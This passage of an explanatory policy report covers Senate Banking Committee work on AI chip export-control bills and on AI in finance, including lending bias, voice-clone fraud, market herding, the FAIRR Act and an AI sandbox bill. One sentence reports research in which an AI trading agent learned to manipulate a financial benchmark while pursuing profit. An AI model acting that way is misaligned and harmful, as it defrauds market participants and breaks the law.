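Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a later, more flexible version to the House defense bill in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) allows a year for the requirement to take effect and accepts site audits or a trusted company's sworn inventory in place of electronic checks. The Commerce Department could not use the amendment to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

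The negotiated version likewise lets Commerce choose between location tracking and inventory monitoring, Faisal reported. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. A law would extend this requirement to Nvidia's competitors and make it harder for Nvidia to drop it.

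### Chipmaking equipment

China could also get around the controls by making more advanced chips itself. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would restrict the machines it needs to do so, and would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ricketts and Kim introduced the bill on April 13, 2026, with Jim Risch of Idaho and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

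The machines include deep ultraviolet immersion lithography tools, which print circuit patterns on silicon using light projected through a thin layer of water. The Dutch company ASML makes most of them. The bill also names several kinds of etching and deposition equipment, and it covers other tools that the four countries can't make well enough or can't make enough of. A second set of restrictions would stop American and allied suppliers from equipping or repairing factories that belong to Huawei, SMIC, China's main memory-chip makers or any Chinese toolmaker. Foreign companies that already run factories in China could keep buying equipment for them.

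Much of the bill concerns allies, because American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The US government would first ask allies to adopt matching controls. If diplomacy failed and an ally still had no matching controls after 150 days, the Commerce Department would impose them itself. It would claim authority over foreign machines that contain any American parts or chips made with American technology, which in practice means almost every advanced tool. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and could lift the controls for an ally that later adopted its own.

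A House substitute for the bill, published in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows 90 days for the first list of equipment, compared with 60 in the Senate bill, and ends the yearly reviews after five years. According to Faisal, the negotiated text keeps the 150 days but softens the rules on repairs, so that companies such as ASML would need a US license to service restricted tools in China. The introduced bill also required licenses but told Commerce to refuse them. The change matters because these machines need regular maintenance, and a factory may be unable to keep producing without it. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

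### The law on investment in China

A related measure, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, became law on December 18, 2025, when Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Unlike CFIUS reviews, it covers American investment in China and other adversaries. It directs the Treasury to ban some investments, and require notice of others, in companies working on technologies such as advanced chips, AI and quantum computing.

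Treasury already ran a narrower program under a 2023 order from President Biden, which a later president could have revoked. The act writes the program into law and gives Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Export controls don't stop American investors from bringing a startup expertise and contacts as well as money.

### A sale to Malaysia

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 10,000 Blackwell chips and plans to rent them to an AI developer in Beijing. The outcome depends first on who owns the cloud company.

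The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would forbid sales of the chips it covers to any buyer whose "ultimate parent company" has its headquarters in China, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Feith told the committee that the existing gap for subsidiaries probably opened when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden administration's diffusion rule in May 2025. The Biden administration had folded the rule on Chinese subsidiaries into the diffusion rule that January, so this protection was apparently dropped too. BIS addressed the gap in May 2026, but a law would be harder to undo by accident.

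As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would not stop the sale if Malaysians own the company. Its ban applies to the business that receives the chips, and the developer in Beijing receives only computing time. The Chip Security Act wouldn't stop the arrangement either, because the chips would be where the seller said they were. It would help only if someone later moved them to China.

The effect of the remaining provision, on remote access, depends heavily on its wording. The certification Banks described in July applies to licenses for weaker chips, so it might not cover a Blackwell sale to a Malaysian-owned company. A general power over remote access would let BIS restrict the rental itself, but BIS would then need the cloud company to identify its customers, who may use shell companies of their own.

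The MATCH Act would not affect this sale. The COINS Act would matter only if an American investor wanted to buy a stake in the Beijing developer.

### Would the bills help?

The committee heard both sides on June 11, 2026. Feith argued that computing power is America's clearest advantage over China and urged senators to pass all three bills. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and a study that put smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025. The study's estimates ranged from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100s to 1.6 million, but even the low figure would be a serious failure of enforcement.

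Mike Flynn (2026) spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies. He objected to putting technical limits into law, arguing that Congress can't predict how chips will develop and "should not attempt to play BIS's role." He preferred giving BIS more money and staff, and supported a proposed budget increase of $215 million, or about 90%.

The 18-month limit on the negotiated ban partly answers the objection, because Congress would soon have to review the numbers. Flynn's alternative also depends on the administration wanting strict controls. In 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on H20 sales within months, and a larger BIS would have carried out both the ban and the reversal more efficiently.

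Flynn also warned that compulsory tracking would make foreign customers suspect that the US government controlled their computers. European officials were already weighing their dependence on foreign cloud services, partly because they feared an American kill switch. Cotton's original bill gave them some reason to worry, since it required Commerce to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. Huizenga's text bans compulsory kill switches, though buyers would still have to trust a later Congress not to lift the ban.

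The two witnesses disagreed less about chipmaking equipment. Flynn said American controls don't work well when allied companies can sell China similar tools, and he wanted the government to negotiate common rules. Feith wanted the same but would let the United States act alone if talks failed. Allies may resent this threat, but without it they can keep selling to China while the negotiations continue.

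Nvidia's main argument for selling to China is that developers who can't buy its chips will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will earn the money to improve its chips. Feith replied that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. He added that Chinese companies could use American chips to build AI models and cloud services that compete with American ones abroad.

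Feith's examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency anyway, but export controls may still speed it up. Beijing's behavior is a bigger problem for Nvidia's argument. China had received no H200s as of April 2026, months after Trump allowed the sales, and Feith thought the Chinese government might be resisting them. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. A ban on Blackwell sales would therefore reduce Nvidia's future business more than its current income.

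### How the bills reached the defense bill

A bill in the Banking Committee's jurisdiction would normally go through a markup, where members amend it and vote on it. The NDAA offers a faster route. The senators managing it collect proposals from other committees into a "manager's amendment" and, by custom, ask each committee's leaders whether they object, so the chair's consent can take the place of a markup. But other committee members then lose the chance to offer changes in public, and the full Senate votes on the chip rules as a small part of a much larger defense bill.

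The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three bills with support from both parties. On July 14, 2026, news broke that the manager's amendment to the Senate NDAA would include them. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The White House had taken no public position by then. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that by late August the White House opposed the bills, as did much of the technology industry. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep them anyway. In September, Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the provisions, according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*.

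Scott had also held back until December 3, when he signaled his support shortly before Huang's hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip bills in the defense bill, and Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval they needed. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN AI, and complained that Huang was now saying he supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

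The defense bill has been more divisive than usual. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats voted that month against starting debate on the Senate version because of its cost and the war with Iran. The chip bills have support in both parties, but disputes unrelated to chips could still delay them. Trump cannot strike out only the chip bills and would have to veto the whole defense bill to block them.

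In remarks his office released on December 6, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He claimed that more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips, but the survey he cited found 57% in favor of strict limits and 36% against. On December 7, Scott said the three bills could be part of the next legislation signed into law, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

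## What has the committee done about AI in finance?

The Banking Committee has moved more slowly on AI in finance than on chip exports. Between 2023 and 2026 it held four main hearings on the subject and approved one major proposal, which would let financial firms test AI products with some rules waived. The proposal is part of a cryptocurrency bill that the full Senate had not passed as of October 22, 2026.

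The committee began with a hearing on September 20, 2023, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025). Brown, then the chairman, worried that AI would give Wall Street new ways to cheat customers. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, replied that banks had used forms of AI for decades and warned regulators not to rush into writing new rules. Both said existing laws against fraud and discrimination apply whether or not a computer makes the decision.

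The witnesses disagreed about when to write rules. Daniel Gorfine, a former innovation chief at the regulator of futures markets, wanted the government to wait until actual risks appeared. He feared that broad rules would scare off small firms and community banks, which can't afford to build something that regulators may later block. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said that acting before harm appears is "sometimes essential to avoiding really terrible outcomes." He pointed out that an AI's mistake can spread widely because many companies may use the same system.

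### Lending and housing

A lending model can discriminate by race even if it has no data on race. American neighborhoods are still segregated, so a person's address is a good clue to their race. If lenders once refused loans in Black neighborhoods, homes there lost value and families built up less credit history. A model trained on those home values and credit histories may give lower scores to people from the same neighborhoods today.

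The committee's housing subcommittee took up this problem on January 31, 2024, in a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2026). Nicholas Schmidt, whose company SolasAI tests algorithms for bias, used home valuation software as an example. The software has to consider location to be accurate, but its valuations then reflect the effects of segregation on prices. Schmidt still thought the software was a small improvement because it removes individual appraisers' prejudices. Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, was more doubtful. She said the software was less accurate in rural areas and in mostly Black and Latino ones.

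The two main laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers loans of all kinds, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and mortgages. Both forbid treating people worse because of their race. Regulators and courts have also applied them to "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another. Under the usual test, a lender can defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need, but can still lose if another method would meet the same need with less harm.

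Suppose a bank has two models that predict defaults equally well. The first approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while the second approves 58% and 48%. The bank would struggle to justify using the first. Choices like this come up often in machine learning, because small changes to the data or settings can produce thousands of models with similar accuracy. Melissa Koide told the committee in 2023 that her research group, FinRegLab, had found that automated searches could find models with smaller gaps between groups.

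Kennedy asked Wellman at that hearing whether the government should overrule a model that all the experts agreed was best at predicting repayment. Wellman answered that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best, since fairness matters too. "You want quotas, in other words, right?" Kennedy asked, and Wellman said no. The disparate impact test doesn't require banks to lend to people who can't repay. But it doesn't define exactly how much accuracy a bank must give up for a fairer result, so Kennedy's question is hard to answer when no fairer model is equally accurate.

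Lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the rejection. FinRegLab found that some tools could reliably identify which facts most affected a complex model's output, although people still had to choose and check the tools. Schmidt told the housing subcommittee that lenders often don't need an opaque model, because simpler ones can be about as accurate.

The government has pulled back from enforcement against disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped looking for disparate impact in its examinations. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

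Congress hasn't changed the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so home buyers and renters can still sue on that basis. The court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does too. At the 2023 hearing, Warren praised the CFPB for acting against biased AI appraisals and misleading chatbots (Senator Warren's office, *At Hearing, Senator Warren Reiterates Importance of CFPB to Enforce Existing Safeguards*, 2023). The Trump administration has since tried to cut most of the bureau's staff, which would leave more enforcement to private lawsuits.

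Renters face similar problems. Tina Smith, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the housing hearing, said landlords in her state were reportedly using AI screening reports with wrong or illegal information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires landlords to tell applicants when they reject them because of such a report, and it lets applicants dispute errors. But the apartment may be gone by the time they get the report corrected. Smith also described a lawsuit against a law firm that allegedly automated its eviction filings and filed 400 in one month, many with errors. Even a mistaken filing can stay in public records and hurt a tenant's next application.

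Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, was concerned about software that recommends rents to competing landlords using data from all of them. Rice said a landlord with few inquiries could still raise rents because its competitors were busy. Warnock called for action on a bill to ban the use of algorithms to coordinate rents, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Senate Banking Turns to AI's Impact on Housing Finance*. The Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known maker of this software, in August 2024. They reached a proposed settlement in November 2025 that would limit RealPage's use of competing landlords' private data.

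### Fraud, and who pays for it

Scammers can use a short recording of someone's voice to make a convincing copy. They can then phone a bank pretending to be the customer, or phone the customer pretending to be a relative in trouble. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, told the 2023 hearing that Americans had reported losing nearly $9 billion to fraud in 2022, more than a quarter of it to impostors. Reported losses rose to $12.5 billion in 2024. These figures cover all kinds of fraud, so they don't show how much AI has added.

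Other figures are harder to assess. Rounds said that criminals using invented identities had cost banks nearly $50 billion in a year, and that as many as 95% of these identities go undetected. If that many go undetected, the total must depend heavily on guesswork. At a securities subcommittee hearing on July 30, 2025, Britt cited a 148% yearly rise in financial fraud driven by generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*.

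Whether the bank or the customer pays usually depends on who sent the money. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to get into an account and transfers money electronically, the customer didn't authorize the payment, so the bank must generally refund all but a small amount if the customer reports the theft promptly. If the cloned voice persuades the customer to send the money, the bank usually owes nothing. Banks therefore have a stronger financial reason to protect their own login systems than to stop customers from being tricked into sending money.

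The witnesses in 2023 agreed that banks should use AI to catch fraud. Rounds later said that AI security tools had prevented more than $50 billion in fraud over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025). Wellman warned of an arms race, because criminals can use any improvement in detection to practice avoiding it. A March 2024 Treasury report found that small banks had much less data than large banks for training fraud detection systems, and that banks shared too little of that data with each other.

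Companies may also have trouble insuring themselves against AI losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the July 2025 hearing that insurers lack the historical data to price these risks, so some exclude them from their policies. A few sell special AI coverage, but he said its limits were too low for larger clients.

### Markets and financial stability

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology. A trading app, for example, might learn which messages make customers trade more often and send those messages because the broker earns money from each trade. The rule would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize such conflicts of interest, not just disclose them.

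Republicans on the committee thought the proposal was far too broad. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming complained at the housing hearing that it could even cover basic spreadsheets. The proposal did define technology to include almost any calculation that guides investment decisions. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Brokers must still act in their customers' best interest when they recommend an investment, but a message that merely encourages trading may not count as a recommendation.

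AI could also make a market panic worse. Suppose 50 funds use models trained on the same data, and the price of a bank's bonds falls by 3%. The models all predict further losses, so the funds sell, which pushes the price down again and leads to more selling. Each fund's model may look sensible by itself, so regulators who examine one firm at a time could miss the danger. A senator raised a version of this problem in July 2025, and witnesses said it already existed, according to Citizen Portal's *Senator Raises Concerns Over AI's Impact on Market Price Discovery*.

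Relying on the same suppliers creates a similar risk. If hundreds of banks use one company's AI model or cloud service, a flaw, outage or cyberattack there could disrupt all of them at once.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, is supposed to watch for dangers that cross agency boundaries. CFPB director Rohit Chopra, a council member, told the committee on November 30, 2023, that opaque AI could turn market "tremors into earthquakes" and might require FSOC to act, according to Law360's *CFPB's Chopra Warns AI Could Spark Flash Crash, Bank Runs* (2023). Two weeks later FSOC named AI as a vulnerability in the financial system for the first time.

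FSOC repeated its concerns in 2024. That December, a second Treasury report urged regulators to look for gaps in their rules and urged firms to check that AI products comply with existing law before using them. Under Bessent, FSOC has put more emphasis on economic growth. In December 2025 it announced a working group on AI to look for ways AI could strengthen the financial system and to monitor the risks AI poses. That July, Nasdaq's president, Tal Cohen, had told senators that the government had no formal task force on AI risks across stock exchanges and needed one.

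In May 2025, GAO found that the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can't examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, although bank regulators can examine those that serve banks. Congress gave the NCUA this power temporarily before 2000, amid fears of widespread computer failures, and let it expire at the end of 2001. GAO again asked Congress to restore it. GAO also recommended that the NCUA give credit unions fuller guidance on managing the risks of AI models, and the NCUA agreed.

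Cyberattacks became a more urgent concern in 2026 after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for government review of advanced models. In a June 8 letter to Scott, Warren argued that AI companies could ignore the process whenever it became inconvenient (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also accused Bessent of weakening banks' defenses through deregulation and asked Scott to call him to testify.

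Warner, a Virginia Democrat and the securities subcommittee's ranking member, took a less confrontational approach to AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. On the same day as Trump's order, he asked Bessent to bring companies and other groups together to clarify how financial firms may use AI agents, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). He argued that unclear rules discourage innovation and put customers at risk.

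At the committee's hearing on June 11, 2026, where Feith and Flynn also discussed chip exports, Warren said AI companies were borrowing more than a trillion dollars to build AI, partly from private credit funds that themselves borrow from banks. She argued that if the companies couldn't repay, the losses could spread to the banks and cause a crash like the one in 2008. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said people who had never invested in AI could still lose their jobs, part of their pensions or their access to credit, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

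The danger depends on how much the banks have lent to these funds and how much the funds' investors can lose before the banks do. Myers West opposed a bailout of AI companies, as did Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, who answered "Goodness no." Scott spent his opening remarks on AI's benefits, including cheaper mortgages and faster fraud detection. He said senators should ask whether a new rule would make it harder for a community bank to lend, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026).

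### The Warner–Kennedy bill

Senators Warner and Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* in December 2023. It would give the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) 180 days to report on AI threats to financial stability and recommend ways to close gaps in the rules. FSOC could then use its existing powers to press each regulator to adopt the recommendations, but a regulator could decline if it explained why. The bill would also restore the credit union agency's power over technology suppliers by deleting the clause that made that power expire.

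The 2023 text would triple the maximum SEC fines for violations that use "machine-manipulated media", meaning video, images or audio that AI has made or altered to deceive. This would cover a fake video of a bank's chief executive announcing that the bank had failed, but not a trading program that manipulated prices without fake media. Higher fines may also do little to deter anonymous scammers abroad.

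Another clause of the 2023 bill deals with trading programs. Wellman told the committee in 2023 that his research had produced an AI that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only goal was profit. Much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts if no person planned the scheme. The clause would treat whoever deployed the AI as having the required intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

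This would stop firms from escaping responsibility by blaming a program, and it would reward those that test and supervise their systems. But "reasonable steps" is vague, and the clause covers "any outcome" of using a model. A small firm that buys software from a large supplier may not know how much testing is enough, or may not be able to do it.

The committee held a hearing in January 2024, according to LegiScan's *US SB3554* (2023), but the bill expired with that Congress. Warner and Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on August 6, 2026, and it went to the Banking Committee. The new version would also give the SEC 180 days to write rules on how brokers and other market participants test, monitor and limit their AI systems, according to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*. Those rules could clarify what "reasonable steps" means, though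 they would give the SEC a role that Republicans resisted in 2023.

### The sandbox bill

Rounds wants regulators to waive some rules so that firms can experiment with AI, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. He introduced the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* on July 29, 2025, with Tillis, Kim and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who is not on the committee. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a matching bill.

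The bill would require seven agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFPB, to set up "AI Innovation Labs." A bank that wanted to test an AI product would name the regulation it wanted waived or changed and propose another way to comply. It would have to explain how the test would benefit the public or its customers, how it would manage the risks, and why the test wouldn't threaten the financial system or national security. The agency would have to approve the application if the bank showed that the application more likely than not met these standards.

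The agency would have 120 days to decide and could take another 120. If it still hadn't decided, the bank would get approval automatically. This protects applicants from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could approve a risky product by missing a deadline. An approved test would run for at least a year, during which other agencies generally couldn't enforce the waived regulation either.

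Rounds argued in July 2025 that sandboxes would let regulators learn about AI without applying outdated rules to it. The American Fintech Council, an industry group, supported the bill. Wellman, who favored earlier regulation, had also suggested sandbox exercises as one way to make chatbots more reliable. Regulators learn more from watching a product in use than from reading a company's plans, and the bill would let them limit the size of each test.

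In August 2026, a coalition of 78 civil rights, labor, consumer and other groups urged the Senate to reject the proposed AI sandbox. They warned of discrimination in lending, abusive debt collection and bad advice from chatbots, and said firms could experiment with "effective impunity," according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026).

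That phrase overstates what the 2025 bill would allow. Agencies could still punish fraud and unsafe banking practices, and could ask a court to stop a test that put consumers in immediate danger. The bill also allows waivers of regulations, but not of the laws behind them. But much of the detail of consumer protection is in regulations, and the bill doesn't require a bank to tell customers they're part of a test. The agencies' yearly reports to Congress couldn't name the companies involved, so outsiders would have trouble checking the results.

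Rounds found a faster way to advance his idea through the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a large cryptocurrency regulation bill. When the Banking Committee marked up the bill in May 2026, members voted 15–9 to add the AI labs, according to Citizen Portal. They then approved the whole bill by the same margin. Senate Republicans kept the labs in the version they released on July 22, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026).

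Because the labs were attached to the crypto bill, disputes over the bill also affect them. On September 15 the Senate failed to advance the bill because Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for further action on October 22, after a 49–50 vote on whether to take it up.
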